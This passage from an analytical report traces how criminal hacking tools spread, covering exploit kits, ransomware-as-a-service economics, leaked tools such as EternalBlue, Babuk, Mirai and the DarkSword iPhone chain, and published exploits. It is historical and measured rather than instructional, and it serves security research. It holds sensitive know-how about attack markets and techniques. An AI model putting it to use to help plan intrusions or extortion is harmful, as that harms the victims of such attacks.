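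The best evidence on the cause comes from Java. On the forum that Allodi studied, sales of new Java exploits fell sharply after 2013, while exploits for Microsoft and Adobe software kept appearing at a steady rate. Fedotov was arrested in 2013, but his arrest should have affected all three. Two other changes affected only Java. Browsers began to block its plug-in, and a Java update tightened its default settings. The sample includes only 15 Java exploits, but the comparison separates the effect of these changes from that of the arrest unusually well.

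Automatic updates also left kits that relied on old exploits with fewer computers to infect, as more people moved to browsers that updated themselves. Of the ten programs that Nappa and colleagues studied, only Chrome, which updated itself, got patches to 90% of vulnerable computers for more than 90% of its groups of flaws. The study shows that automatic updates close the patching gap that kits depended on, but it did not measure their effect on kits.

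The removal of Flash came too late to have started the decline. Adobe stopped supporting Flash at the end of 2020, more than four years after Angler disappeared. Browsers had restricted it well before then, which may have kept the surviving kits from recovering.

The shrinking number of vulnerable browsers probably mattered most. Old plug-ins were still widespread when police arrested Fedotov, and a new kit soon dominated the market. By the time Angler ended, there were fewer easy targets, and the rivals that took over its customers invested less. No study has separated these causes, and some of the later stagnation may have come from losing Angler's developers, who were among the most capable in the trade.

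### A supplier who can be disrupted

Customers of exploit kits did not need skill themselves because they relied on a few skilled suppliers. One arrest therefore cut off more than a thousand criminals, most of whom presumably could not have written a replacement. Each kit also produced web addresses with the same pattern for every customer, so defenders could recognise many customers at once. The kits were poorly secured as well. Eshete and colleagues analysed the code of 30 kits and found more than 180 flaws in 16 of them.

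Cutting off a supplier has a lasting effect only if customers can't find another. Grier and colleagues warned in 2012, before either arrest, that many other kits could replace any that disappeared. Bans by the developer of a closed AI model have the same limit. AI may also reduce the need for a criminal supplier. Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, says that AI agents' ability to build exploit kits helped shorten time-to-exploit in 2025. An attacker who builds a kit this way depends on the model's provider, unless the model is open-weight.

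Kit suppliers could also change their product. Ransomware had become an important part of what kits delivered, and Trend Micro's *Exploits as a Service* estimated in 2016 that at least 18% of known ransomware families arrived through them. American prosecutors allege that Silnikau later created his own ransomware operation, Ransom Cartel, and ran it from May 2021, according to OCCRP's *Ransomware Kingpin Extradited to U.S. Faces Decades in Prison*.

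## Ransomware-as-a-service: dividing the work

An exploit kit gave criminals a way into other people's computers, but they still had to work out how to make money from that access. Ransomware-as-a-service supplies nearly everything needed for the crime. A developer writes the ransomware and runs the websites used for extortion. Other criminals, called affiliates, use these to attack victims and give the developer a share of each ransom.

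The developer maintains a control panel, where affiliates prepare a copy of the malware for each attack, and a leak site, which publishes the files of victims who refuse to pay. Many developers also handle negotiations and payments, but LockBit, for several years the best-known service, left both to its affiliates, according to Sophos' *LockBit in Action*. The affiliate takes control of the victim's network, steals files and runs the ransomware. Some affiliates break in themselves, while others get in through an access broker.

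LockBit's developer typically took 20% of a ransom and left the rest to the affiliate, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Russian National with Developing and Operating LockBit Ransomware*. A later service, RansomHub, took only 10% but asked new affiliates for a $5,000 deposit. That figure comes from *M-Trends 2026*, the annual report of Mandiant, a Google company that investigates break-ins. Both services left affiliates most of the money, which suggests that people who can carry out an attack are harder to find than ransomware.

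Ransomware groups pay access brokers either a share of the profits or a fixed price. Mandiant found groups offering shares of 20% to 50% for access to a network. The average fixed price fell from about $1,427 in early 2023 to $439 in early 2026, according to Darkweb IQ figures in Chainalysis's *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* (2026). Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments, estimates that in 2025 brokers received at least $14 million and ransomware groups about $820 million. Access is therefore a small cost for ransomware groups, especially since some of the $14 million came from brokers buying from one another.

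### The size of LockBit

American prosecutors allege that Dmitry Khoroshev, a Russian, ran LockBit from September 2019 to May 2024. According to the indictment, he and his affiliates attacked more than 2,500 victims in at least 120 countries and collected at least $500 million, of which he received at least $100 million. No court has tested these figures, but the two amounts are consistent with the 20% share.

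British police took over LockBit's systems in February 2024. In the seized data they found 194 affiliates, who had built more than 7,000 attacks since June 2022, according to the National Crime Agency's *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned*. Building an attack means preparing the malware, which an affiliate may never use. At least 2,110 victims entered some form of negotiation.

LockBit's share of all ransomware attacks is much less certain. Canada's cyber intelligence agency put it at 44% in February 2023, but officials said 25% at the time of the takedown. The Record's *Police plan week of LockBit revelations after capturing ‘unprecedented’ intelligence* points out that no objective measure exists.

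Khoroshev was either unable or unwilling to exert much control over his affiliates. When one of them attacked a children's hospital in December 2022, LockBit apologised, gave the hospital the means to unlock its files and announced that it had expelled the attacker. The police found that the affiliate had stayed, built 127 attacks and received several ransoms.

### Training manuals

A ransomware service also has to teach its affiliates how to attack. On 5 August 2021, a former affiliate of Conti, another large ransomware group, posted its training documents on a Russian-language forum. Flashpoint's *Disgruntled Conti Affiliate Leaks Ransomware Training Documents* says that Conti normally used the documents to introduce new affiliates to the work. Threatpost reported that the leaker was angry at having received only $1,500 and complained that "they recruit suckers and divide the money among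 themselves".

The documents explained how to carry out an attack, from breaking in to locking the files, including how to use the separate tools together. Anyone on the forum could now read them, and taking down Conti's servers would not change that. No one seems to have measured how many attackers learned from the leak, but the documents show what Conti expected an ordinary affiliate to know by the summer of 2021.

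### How data-theft extortion spread

That training covered stealing a victim's data before encrypting it, according to The Record's *Disgruntled ransomware affiliate leaks the Conti gang's technical manuals* (2021). Ransomware gangs had mostly relied on encryption alone, and a victim with good backups could refuse to pay. A threat to publish stolen files works even on a victim who can restore everything.

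Blackmail with stolen data is older than ransomware, but the Maze group made combining the two prominent. In November 2019 it published files from Allied Universal, an American security company that had not paid. REvil, a service with many affiliates, first published a victim's data in January 2020. The recorded diffusion lag is therefore about two months if REvil's affiliates were the first commodity users, and close to zero if some of Maze's own attackers already were. By August 2021, 21 months after the Allied Universal leak, the method was routine enough to be in Conti's manuals. It probably became general practice earlier, because a manual records what a group already does.

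Maze's method spread much faster than the Duqu font exploit, which took about a year to reach exploit kits. Maze had to publicise its threat to leak stolen data for the threat to work, so every rival could see the method and judge whether it made money. Rivals needed a website and some storage to copy it. Once a developer had set up a leak site, all the affiliates could use it.

Extortion over stolen data has since become somewhat less effective. Victims who pay have only the attackers' promise to delete the data, and the police found that LockBit did not routinely do so. In 2025, Mandiant saw ransomware groups concentrate on destroying backups and other systems that victims need for recovery, which makes encryption effective again. Other groups, according to Chainalysis, studied the stolen files to make more specific threats.

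### From eight hours to 22 seconds

When one group breaks in and another carries out the extortion, Mandiant measures the time between the earliest trace of each group in the network. The median fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025.

The 22-second figure mostly reflects a change in when brokers sell access, and does not mean that criminals now attack a thousand times faster. A broker used to break in first, offer the access on a forum and wait for a buyer. Now the broker often has a customer before breaking in, and installs the customer's malware as part of the first infection, usually by an automated process. Mandiant counts the customer's group as present from that moment, even if none of its members looks at the network for hours.

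One case from 2025 shows how attackers divide the work. A group that specialises in gaining access infected a computer through a hacked website. About 70 minutes later, it installed a tool belonging to a second group, which overlaps with the Russian gang Evil Corp. The second group started using the tool 45 minutes later, then stole terabytes of data, destroyed the backups and locked the systems with ransomware from a third party, RansomHub.

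The median comes from a minority of break-ins. Hand-offs occurred in 9% of Mandiant's investigations in 2025, up from 4% in 2022, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. They matter more in ransomware cases. Of the ransomware attacks whose starting point Mandiant could identify, 30% began with an earlier break-in by another group, twice the share in 2024. This was the most common starting point.

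The change removes most of the time defenders had to deal with a small infection before it became a serious attack. In one case Mandiant describes, an access group got into a company through a fake version of a popular program that an employee had downloaded, and a ransomware group then attacked. While investigators were still cleaning up, the same access group got in again through another fake program and passed the access to a different customer. The security team was already on alert and removed the intruders within two hours.

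### How much skill an affiliate still needs

People often say that ransomware-as-a-service lets anyone carry out an attack. After reading the Conti documents, Cisco Talos concluded that the group had operators of all skill levels and that some newcomers could use its playbook to break into a major company's network. Talos was judging what the playbook makes possible, whereas LockBit's records show how affiliates actually fared. The table counts every affiliate who negotiated with a victim as having also built an attack.

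| How far the affiliate got | Affiliates | Share of the 194 |
|---|---|---|
| Never built an attack | 46 | 24% |
| Built an attack but never negotiated | 29 | 15% |
| Negotiated but apparently received no ransom | 39 | 20% |
| Apparently received a ransom | 80 | 41% |

Up to 114 affiliates therefore paid thousands to join and earned nothing. Some may have lacked skill, but others may have joined shortly before the takedown or been unlucky. If one in three negotiations ended in payment, for example, an affiliate with three negotiations would have a 30% chance of earning nothing. The 75 who never reached a negotiation are stronger evidence that having the tool was not enough.

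Rented ransomware is of little use until someone controls much of the victim's network. An affiliate has to get from the first machine to the accounts that run the others, find files worth stealing, and keep the victim from restoring backups. In the ransomware cases Mandiant investigated in 2025, attackers used legitimate and commercial tools much more often than malware. Much of the work therefore requires the knowledge of a competent system administrator rather than the ability to write exploits.

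Darkweb IQ attributes the fall in the average price of access to an influx of cheap access with limited uses, but says access that gives control of a company's whole network still sells at a premium. Buyers are evidently willing to pay someone else to do the difficult middle part of the attack, which criminals have also begun to hand to AI agents.

Results also vary widely between services. FinCEN's *Ransomware Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data Between 2022 and 2024* (2025), from the US Treasury's financial crime agency, counts 267 kinds of ransomware in banks' reports. The top ten earned about $1.5 billion of the $2.1 billion total. The ALPHV service brought in about $395 million from 353 incidents, an average of $1.1 million, while Phobos brought in $13 million from 202, an average of about $66,000. Some of the gap must come from the choice of victims, but getting deep enough into a large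 company to demand millions also takes skill.

Not all affiliates are beginners. Computer Weekly's *Unmasked* reports that the National Crime Agency identified a prominent member of Evil Corp as a LockBit affiliate. The Evil Corp-linked group in the RansomHub case used to have its own ransomware, and Mandiant has suggested that it switched to rented services to hide its identity and avoid sanctions. The number of attacks with rented tools is therefore a poor measure of the number of unskilled attackers.

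Ransomware-as-a-service seems to have made extortion possible for people who could navigate a company network but not write ransomware or run a leak site. There is less evidence that it turned complete novices into successful attackers.

### What the takedowns changed

The police operation against LockBit seriously damaged the group. By May 2024 it had 69 active affiliates, and its monthly attacks in the UK had fallen by 73%. The remaining attacks appeared to come from less skilled affiliates and had less impact, even though these affiliates used the same service. The police also made LockBit look untrustworthy by publishing a list of its affiliates and reporting that some victims who paid had received unlocking tools that did not work.

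The effect on ransomware as a whole is harder to see. American authorities had disrupted ALPHV in December 2023, so two of the largest services were struggling at the start of 2024. FinCEN's figures for that year show payments falling by a third, from about $1.1 billion to $734 million, but incidents falling by only 2%, from 1,512 to 1,476. The takedowns may have removed the groups that were best at obtaining large ransoms, while most of the attackers kept attacking. But payments had risen by 77% the year before, and the 2024 total was still above the 2022 total of roughly $620 million. Because payments vary so much from year to year, one year's fall is weak evidence that the takedowns reduced them. The figures also depend on what banks notice and report, and include some attempted payments.

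Chainalysis estimates that ransomware payments worldwide fell by 8% in 2025, from $892 million to $820 million. Even this small fall may not be real, because Chainalysis raises its estimates as it identifies more payments. Its first estimate for 2024 was $813 million, slightly below the $820 million it first estimated for 2025.

Ransomware groups claimed 50% more victims on their leak sites in 2025 than in 2024, the most on record. Some of the claims are false, and some groups reposted old victims, as LockBit had done after its takedown. The share of victims who paid fell from 63% to 29%, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%*. If these figures are right, about 30% fewer victims paid in 2025 than in 2024, and the average payment rose. Chainalysis gives some of the credit to police action, better incident handling and closer attention from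 regulators, but nobody has separated their effects.

Most of the affiliates seem to have moved to other services. Qilin and Akira, which had existed since 2022 and 2023, named the most victims in 2025, when by one count as many as 85 extortion groups were active. Mandiant tracks one group that has used ransomware from DarkSide, LockBit and Hunters International and is probably now using Qilin's. RansomHub was already in use the month of the LockBit takedown. When it shut down abruptly in April 2025, the total number of attacks kept growing.

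Disrupting a ransomware service scattered the attackers more than it slowed the spread of hacking techniques. Unlike most exploit kit customers, a ransomware affiliate who knows how to take over a network keeps that knowledge when a service closes, and can join another service or use leaked ransomware code. Unskilled affiliates lose more because they need a service that will accept and train them, but with dozens of groups competing, they can probably find one quickly.

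Police have therefore started to go after the suppliers that many groups share. In May 2025, an international operation called Endgame seized servers behind several kinds of malware that ransomware groups used to get into victims' networks. The founder of eCrime.ch, which tracks ransomware victims, thinks such shared tools and the access brokers are now the most effective targets. So far, the operation has had no visible lasting effect on the market for access. Darkweb IQ counted 725 private offers of access in May and 1,127 in June. The count fell to 460 in November but was back up to 675 by January 2026, slightly above the January 2025 count.

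## Leaked and stolen tools

A criminal who rents an exploit kit or joins a ransomware service depends on a supplier, who can raise the price, turn customers away or get arrested. A leak ends that dependence. Once someone publishes an attack tool or sells a stolen copy, its makers no longer decide who uses it, and nobody can recall the copies, as with the published weights of an AI model. Some leaked tools reached new criminals within days, but one attracted little interest for about a year.

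### Exploits from the NSA

The Equation Group is the security industry's name for a highly skilled hacking group that researchers widely link to the US National Security Agency (NSA). In August 2016, an unknown group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published samples of the Equation Group's tools and offered the rest to the highest bidder. On 14 April 2017, the Shadow Brokers released a large final batch for free. It contained several exploits for the file-sharing service in Windows, including EternalBlue and EternalRomance, and a backdoor named DoublePulsar, which lets an intruder run further programs on a computer. An attacker with these tools could take over a machine across a network without its user doing anything.

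Microsoft had fixed the flaws in March, a month before the leak, but many organisations had not installed the fix. According to Proofpoint, criminals were using EternalBlue by 2 May at the latest to install cryptocurrency-mining software on other people's computers. WannaCry, ransomware that used EternalBlue to copy itself between machines, followed on 12 May, 28 days after the leak. It infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted around a third of the hospital trusts in England.

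The mining campaign, which came no more than 18 days after the leak, marks the first use by ordinary attackers better than WannaCry does. WannaCry is the usual example of criminals using a state tool, but the American and British governments later blamed North Korea for it.

Another state had some of the tools much earlier. Symantec's *Buckeye* describes a Chinese espionage group of that name, also known as APT3, that used a variant of DoublePulsar against a target in Hong Kong on 31 March 2016. An hour later it attacked an educational institution in Belgium. This was more than a year before the Shadow Brokers published DoublePulsar, and Microsoft had not yet fixed either of the two flaws that Buckeye exploited.

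Buckeye had the tools early, but this seems to have done little to spread them. The known victims up to September 2017 were in Hong Kong, Belgium, Luxembourg, the Philippines and Vietnam, and the aim was probably to steal information. There is no sign that criminals had the tools during that year.

### How a victim can capture a tool

An exploit that works over a network has to be sent to the victim's machine, so a victim who records the traffic has a copy of whatever arrived. Buckeye probably got its exploit this way. The best evidence is in the code, which Lechtik and Grossman (2019) analysed in *UPSynergy* for the security company Check Point.

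Programs that connect to Windows file sharing normally generate new values for certain fields each time they connect. Buckeye's tool had some of these values fixed in its code, as if its programmers had copied them from a recorded connection. It also contained message fragments it never used, and what looked like the names of a computer and one of its users.

Buckeye had also found its own zero-day to make the exploit work on newer versions of Windows. A group with the Equation Group's full collection would not have needed one, because another tool in it already solved that problem. Symantec also noticed that Buckeye never used the Equation Group's program for managing its exploits. Symantec considered captured traffic a more likely source than theft from a poorly secured server or a leak by an insider, but could not rule out theft or a leak.

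Lechtik and Grossman think the recording most likely came from a Chinese machine that the NSA had attacked while Buckeye was monitoring it. Rebuilding the exploit would then have taken a fraction of the work that the original did. It still took programmers who understood the inner workings of Windows and could find a new flaw in it, which is far beyond the ability of a commodity actor. When a tool can only be captured in pieces, those pieces are mostly useful to other sophisticated actors.

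### Why Babuk's code took a year to matter

Babuk was a ransomware group whose developer leaked its source code in September 2021. The most valuable part was a locker, or file-encrypting program, for VMware ESXi. Companies use ESXi to run many virtual computers on one physical server, so an attacker who locks that server can disable dozens of systems at once.

*Hypervisor Ransomware*, from SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, looked for ransomware derived from the leaked Babuk code. The researchers built the locker from the leaked source and compared it with samples from real attacks. They found ten kinds of ransomware with VMware lockers based on Babuk, which appeared between the second half of 2022 and the first half of 2023. Until early 2022 there was little sign of anyone using the code, apart from a short-lived "Babuk 2.0" and an occasional new ransomware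 program for Windows.

The gangs that could have used the code first may have lacked people who could work with it. Ransomware developers mostly knew Windows, and the VMware locker was a Linux program. Even Conti, one of the largest groups, had trouble getting its own VMware locker to work in early 2021, according to its leaked chats. A working version appeared in April 2022, and an earlier prototype closely resembles Babuk's code. If Conti borrowed from the leak, it needed about seven months to turn the code into a product, even though it was well staffed.

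The resemblance could have a cause other than the leak. A prototype linked to REvil also shares code with Babuk, and REvil was using a VMware locker by June 2021, three months before the leak. SentinelLABS suggests that the three groups may have hired the same developer, or that smaller leaks had circulated among them earlier.

Many criminals also didn't need the code at first. ALPHV, Black Basta, Hive and LockBit had VMware lockers with no obvious similarity to Babuk's, and an affiliate could rent one of those. The groups that adopted the code include Play, which had no known Linux version of its ransomware before, and Ransom House, which originally claimed to steal data without encrypting it. Both were already extorting companies, and the leak gave them another way to do it.

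Part of the apparent delay may be a delay in detection, because cybercrime researchers concentrate on Windows and may have missed early Linux versions. But even if the earliest adopters started several months before anyone noticed, the code spread slowly for something free and public.

### Zeus, Mirai and the LockBit builder

In September 2022, a year after the Babuk leak, someone with a grievance against LockBit published the builder for its latest Windows ransomware. A builder is a program that turns a few settings, such as the text of the ransom note, into finished malware. A gang called Bl00dy was using the leaked builder in attacks within about a week.

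The LockBit and Babuk leaks both gave extortionists free ransomware, but LockBit's ran on the systems they knew best and needed almost no programming. They had to compile, adapt and test Babuk's VMware code on systems that few of them understood. The comparison is imperfect because LockBit was also much better known, and a new gang could profit from its reputation.

Source code can spread quickly too. The Mirai malware took over internet-connected cameras and routers by trying factory-set passwords, then used them to flood websites with traffic. In September 2016 its operators knocked the Krebs on Security site offline. One of them posted the code on a forum on 30 September, apparently so that having a copy would no longer incriminate him. The internet company Level 3 soon counted 493,000 infected devices, up from 213,000 before the release.

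On 21 October, three weeks after the release, a network built with a variant of Mirai overwhelmed Dyn, a company that helped direct traffic to Twitter, Netflix and many other sites. One of the people responsible was a minor at the time and later pleaded guilty. Mirai's code was fairly simple and came with instructions, its targets rarely received updates, and people were already paying for attacks on websites and game servers.

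Zeus, malware that stole online banking passwords, spread by a slower and more commercial route. Its author had been selling it for years when the source code leaked in May 2011. Other developers used the code to create their own products, including Ice IX later that year and Citadel around the turn of 2012. Citadel's sellers offered customer support and let buyers suggest new features. American prosecutors later estimated that Citadel infected about 11 million computers and caused more than $500 million in losses. Most of the criminals who benefited from the leak therefore never had to work with the code, because a few capable developers turned it into products they could buy.

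### Coruna: three users in one year

iPhones were long an exception to this pattern. Breaking into one takes a chain of exploits. One runs the attacker's code in the browser, and others get past the phone's remaining defences until the attacker controls the device. These chains cost so much to develop that few attackers other than spyware vendors and states had them.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026), published on 3 March, describes how one set of them spread. Coruna is an exploit kit with 23 exploits in five full chains. It works on iPhones running iOS 13.0, from September 2019, to iOS 17.2.1, from December 2023. Google's team saw three groups use it in 2025:

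- In February, a customer of a surveillance company used it in highly targeted attacks. Google named neither the customer nor the company.
- In the summer, a suspected Russian espionage group placed it on many hacked Ukrainian websites, including those of shops and local services. It attacked only selected iPhone users in a particular area.
- By the end of the year, a financially motivated group in China was using it on a very large number of fake finance websites, which attacked any vulnerable iPhone that visited, wherever it was.

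The Russian group's version was identical to the one from February. The Chinese criminals installed malware that a spyware vendor would not normally use. It searched the phone for phrases such as "bank account" and had modules for stealing from 18 apps, most of them cryptocurrency wallets. The exploits had comments in native English, while the malware's messages were in Chinese and some of its comments looked as if an AI model had written them. The criminals seem to have added their own malware to somebody else's exploits.

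The criminals using the Coruna kit once put a test version online with the exploits and their internal code names visible, which is how Google learned the kit's name. *Cybercriminals are increasingly infecting regular people with spyware* (Smalley, 2026) reports that criminals used the kit to steal cryptocurrency from more than 42,000 devices through fake Chinese-language finance sites.

The recorded diffusion lag is about ten months, from February to the end of 2025, but the true lag is probably longer, because Google is unlikely to have caught the kit's first use. Attackers had exploited the browser flaw used in the February attack before Apple fixed it in January 2024, and two other flaws that Coruna exploits were used in a spying campaign that Kaspersky discovered in 2023. This doesn't prove that Coruna existed then, since someone else may have found the same flaws independently.

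By the time the criminals had Coruna, it could only infect phones that had missed nearly two years of updates. Such a kit is of little use to an intelligence agency whose one target has an updated phone, but a thief can try it on everyone who visits a website and needs only a few of them to have outdated phones. This may explain why expensive exploits get resold. Google Threat Intelligence Group could not establish how Coruna passed from one group to the next, but thought the pattern suggested an active market for "second hand" zero-day exploits. It also warned that several groups now had advanced techniques they could reuse with newly found flaws.

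### Who made Coruna

Google's report does not identify the kit's developer. *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (Schneier on Security, 2026) collects some of the evidence for the claim that it came from an American contractor. Rocky Cole, a co-founder of the phone security company iVerify, told WIRED that Coruna had cost millions of dollars to develop and resembled tools that others had publicly attributed to the US government. Two former employees of the defence contractor L3Harris told TechCrunch that the company's hacking division, Trenchant, had developed at least part of it. Both knew about its iPhone tools from working there, but neither would be named.

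How the kit got out is less certain. Peter Williams, a former Trenchant executive, pleaded guilty to stealing and selling exploits and received a seven-year prison sentence in February 2026. Pixel Envy's summary of the TechCrunch article says that he sold exploits to a Russian company, but that it was still unclear how this toolkit leaked. In November, Smalley wrote that Coruna had been stolen from a defence contractor and was directly tied to Williams's actions, but did not say who had established this.

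Coruna seems likely to have originated in the United States, since the former employees' account fits iVerify's separate analysis of the code. The link to Williams is plausible but weaker. If he sold Coruna, it was available to outsiders before it appeared in the summer of 2025, and perhaps before Google first saw it that February.

### DarkSword: several buyers, then a public leak

DarkSword is a newer iPhone exploit chain that uses six flaws and works on iOS 18.4 to 18.7. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) traces it to early November 2025, when an unidentified group attacked people in Saudi Arabia through a fake Snapchat site. Later that month, the Turkish spyware vendor PARS Defense was using it in Turkey, and in January 2026 another PARS Defense customer used it in Malaysia. By December 2025, the Russian group that had used Coruna was attacking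 Ukrainians with DarkSword.

Small mistakes in the code suggest that these groups had acquired DarkSword rather than written it. The version used in Saudi Arabia did not recognise iOS 18.7, which had been out for two months, so its author had probably finished it well before the attacks. When the group added an exploit for 18.7, the code sent it to every iPhone, whatever its version. PARS Defense's copy and the Russian group's copy both chose the right exploit each time, but the Russian group's lacked support for 18.7, even though that group was using it later than the others. The groups seem to have received different copies and modified them with varying skill.

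Google published these findings on 18 March 2026. Within about a week, somebody posted a newer version of DarkSword on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. According to Tom's Guide's *'Darksword' exploit just went global*, the leaker seemed to have captured it from a live attack, and it would work "out of the box". DarkSword is written entirely in JavaScript, the language of web pages, so a victim's browser has to download the attack as readable code. The leaker may have only needed to save the files, whereas Buckeye had to reconstruct an exploit from recorded traffic.

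Apple had already fixed all six flaws, the last of them in iOS 26.3, but many people had not updated. Hackread's *DarkSword iPhone Exploit Leaked Online, Hundreds of Millions at Risk* reported iVerify's estimate that about 270 million devices were vulnerable. Allan Liska of the security company Recorded Future, quoted by CyberScoop, worried that the leak would "democratize" iPhone exploits, which had largely been limited to states because of their cost.

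That is roughly what happened. By 4 August, seven or eight independent groups were using the leaked code, according to *Код взлома айфонов, случайно попавший на GitHub* (Antipov, 2026), an article on a Russian security news site. One criminal campaign may have started much earlier. *MoldyRoost* (Roshan and Stein, 2026) linked more than 480 advertising domains to a campaign that ran from 12 May to mid-November and targeted people in over 47 countries. Anyone who tapped one of its adverts on a vulnerable iPhone risked losing passwords, messages and cryptocurrency. If the campaign used DarkSword from the beginning, criminals were using it about seven weeks after the leak.

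MoldyRoost's operators used two exploit kits written by others, Coruna and DarkSword. They supplied the advertising accounts, the disguised web pages and a program that picked a kit to suit each phone's version of iOS. They also recorded which advert had led to each stolen wallet. Other criminals bought expired web domains from which ordinary sites were still loading code, and sold the resulting traffic to gangs that used the two kits. The business model was the same as that of Blackhole and Angler, which targeted Java and Flash rather than iPhones.

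The operators were also trying to attack iPhones that the leaked exploits didn't cover. Their code had places for two more kits, one for iPhones with software too new for Coruna and too old for DarkSword, and one for phones already patched against DarkSword. The copy that Roshan and Stein found lacked some of the necessary files, so it is unclear whether either kit worked on its intended phones.

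Skilled groups also used the leaked kit. In mid-October 2026, the French security company Sekoia discovered attacks that used DarkSword's exploits against visitors to hacked websites, some connected with the war in Ukraine. The Hacker News' *APT29-Linked Hackers Hijack Web Analytics Script to Deliver iOS and Android Exploits* (2026) reports that Sekoia attributed the attacks to APT29, a Russian state group.

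The largest known attempt to reach iPhones came on 16 November, when an attacker inserted code into the websites of at least 178 organisations, including CNN, the BBC and Zoom. The attacker used a flaw in Optimizely, a service those sites used to test changes to their pages. The Hacker News' *Hijacked Optimizely Scripts Served Card Skimmer and iOS Exploit Kits* (2026) says the code was set up to load iPhone exploit kits, which Roshan and Stein identify as Coruna and DarkSword. There were no reports of iPhones being taken over, and most of the sites were clean again within a day.

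iVerify's figures give some idea of how common such infections have become. In its scans of consumers' phones it found 1.07 infections per 1,000 scans, and criminals using Coruna or DarkSword accounted for about 75% of everything it detected, Smalley reports. The remainder was commercial spyware such as Pegasus. In 2024 iVerify had found Pegasus on 2.5 of every 1,000 devices, but the people who had their phones checked then were often those with reason to suspect spying, so the two rates are not comparable. Even the recent rate may be too high for the general public, because people chose to be scanned, and iVerify sells protection against these attacks. The 75% is more informative. Criminals now appear to be behind most detected spyware infections of iPhones, less than a year after Google first saw them with such a kit.

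### What decides the delay after a leak

The table compares the cases by the four dates. For tools that criminals made, the third date is the first known use by people outside the original group and its customers.

| Tool | First known use | Available to others | First new criminal users | Widespread use | Delay after availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA-linked Windows exploits | March 2016, by Buckeye | 14 April 2017 | By 2 May 2017 | May 2017 | At most 18 days |
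| LockBit builder | Mid-2022 | September 2022 | September 2022 | Before the leak, through affiliates | About a week |
| Mirai | Mid-2016 | 30 September 2016 | October 2016 | October 2016 | At most three weeks |
| Zeus | 2007 | May 2011 | Later in 2011 | Before the leak, through sales | Some months |
| Babuk's VMware locker | 2021 | September 2021 | April 2022 if Conti used it, otherwise late 2022 | By mid-2023 | Seven months to over a year |
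| Coruna | February 2025 | Unknown | Late 2025 | 2026 | Unknown |
| DarkSword | November 2025 | March 2026 | Between May and August 2026 | By November 2026 | Seven weeks to four months |

The dates for widespread use are the least reliable, because nobody has applied the same threshold to all seven tools. The table also includes only famous cases, so the typical delay may be longer than it suggests.

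How quickly a leaked tool spreads seems to depend mostly on how much work it needs before it can run and how many criminals can do that work. The LockBit builder and the NSA-linked exploits were working products, and criminals were using them within weeks. Babuk's VMware source code needed a Linux programmer. Mirai was also source code, but it spread within three weeks. A few skilled people can also do the work for everyone else, as Citadel's developers did with Zeus.

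Criminals also need enough vulnerable targets. A patch reduces the number, but some usually remain. WannaCry struck two months after Microsoft released its fix, and Coruna was still profitable after nearly two years. When there is no patch, as with the Flash exploits from Hacking Team, criminals have a strong reason to act quickly.

The third condition is a way to make money. For most of the iPhone's history, a thief who broke into a random person's phone would have found little that was easy to sell. Cryptocurrency wallets changed that. Before DarkSword leaked, the Chinese group had already shown with Coruna that stealing from them worked. Babuk's code, by contrast, offered little extra income to gangs that already had a VMware locker or could rent one.

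DarkSword met all three conditions on the day it leaked, but the first known criminal campaign began at least about seven weeks later. The delay was shorter for the NSA-linked exploits, which could attack computers directly over the internet. Criminals with DarkSword first had to get people to open a web page, and MoldyRoost's operators built a large advertising business to do it. Some groups may also have started sooner without anyone noticing.

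Defenders can do little about a leaked tool, but they can still reduce the number of targets. On 30 November 2026, eight months after the DarkSword leak, WhatsApp announced that it would require everyone with a vulnerable version of iOS to update. It would also log out users whose phones showed signs of an attack. Telegram had sent its users a similar warning days earlier. Neither company named the malware, but *WhatsApp to Force iPhone Users to Update iOS* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes kits like Coruna and DarkSword as the likely cause.

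## Published flaws, exploit code and security-testing tools

Attackers also learn a great deal from people who publish information lawfully. Software makers announce flaws and release fixes, researchers explain how the flaws work, and other companies sell or give away tools for breaking into networks with the owner's permission. They do this to help defenders, but attackers can use the same information and tools.

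### How a patch gives away the flaw

A patch changes the faulty part of a program, so anyone who compares the old and new versions can see where the flaw was, even if the maker describes it vaguely. In 2008 Brumley and colleagues showed that software could generate some exploits from a patch automatically.

AI models may be making it easier to exploit published flaws. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google's researchers think it may be more efficient for attackers to have AI tools analyse patches, announcements and published code than to look for new zero-days.

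Public exploit code saves an attacker more work. An attacker who has only the patch must locate the flaw, work out how to trigger it and make the attack reliable. Researchers often publish a proof of concept, which is code that shows that a flaw is real, and a good one takes care of the first two steps. A polished exploit in a testing tool takes care of all three, so the user mainly has to choose a target.

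Much of the published code is useless, though. The security company VulnCheck had reviewed more than 17,800 public exploits and write-ups by mid-August 2026, compared with just over 20,000 in all of 2025. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reports that fake AI-written exploits are now common for prominent flaws, and that the usual reason for rejecting an entry is that it contains no exploit code. The number of published exploits is therefore a poor guide to how many an unskilled attacker could use.

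### What happens to attacks after disclosure

In *Before We Knew It*, Bilge and Dumitras (2012) measured how attacks changed once flaws became public. They used Symantec's records of programs downloaded to 11 million Windows computers from February 2008 onwards, including malicious files that nobody recognised at the time. They took publicly known flaws, identified the malware that exploited each one, and searched the records for its earliest appearance. They counted a flaw as a zero-day if a file exploiting it had appeared before the flaw was disclosed.

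"Before We Knew It", a 2012 study, found 18 zero-days (flaws that attackers exploited before they were publicly disclosed), 11 of which nobody had previously identified as such. Attackers had used the 18 flaws for an average of 312 days before disclosure. Most of these attacks hit few computers. Eight of the flaws affected no more than three computers each in the data, but attackers had used another against 1.5 million machines.

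After disclosure, the number of attacks grew by a factor of 2 to 100,000, and the number of different malicious files exploiting the flaws grew by a factor of 183 to 85,000. Bilge and Dumitras doubted that attackers had merely repackaged the same files, and thought that other malware was probably reusing exploits already known to work.

The 312 days are a rough estimate of the first part of the diffusion lag, from first use to availability. The true average may be longer, because some attacks could have started before the records began. The second part was often short. Among flaws that attackers first exploited after disclosure, 42% were exploited within 30 days.

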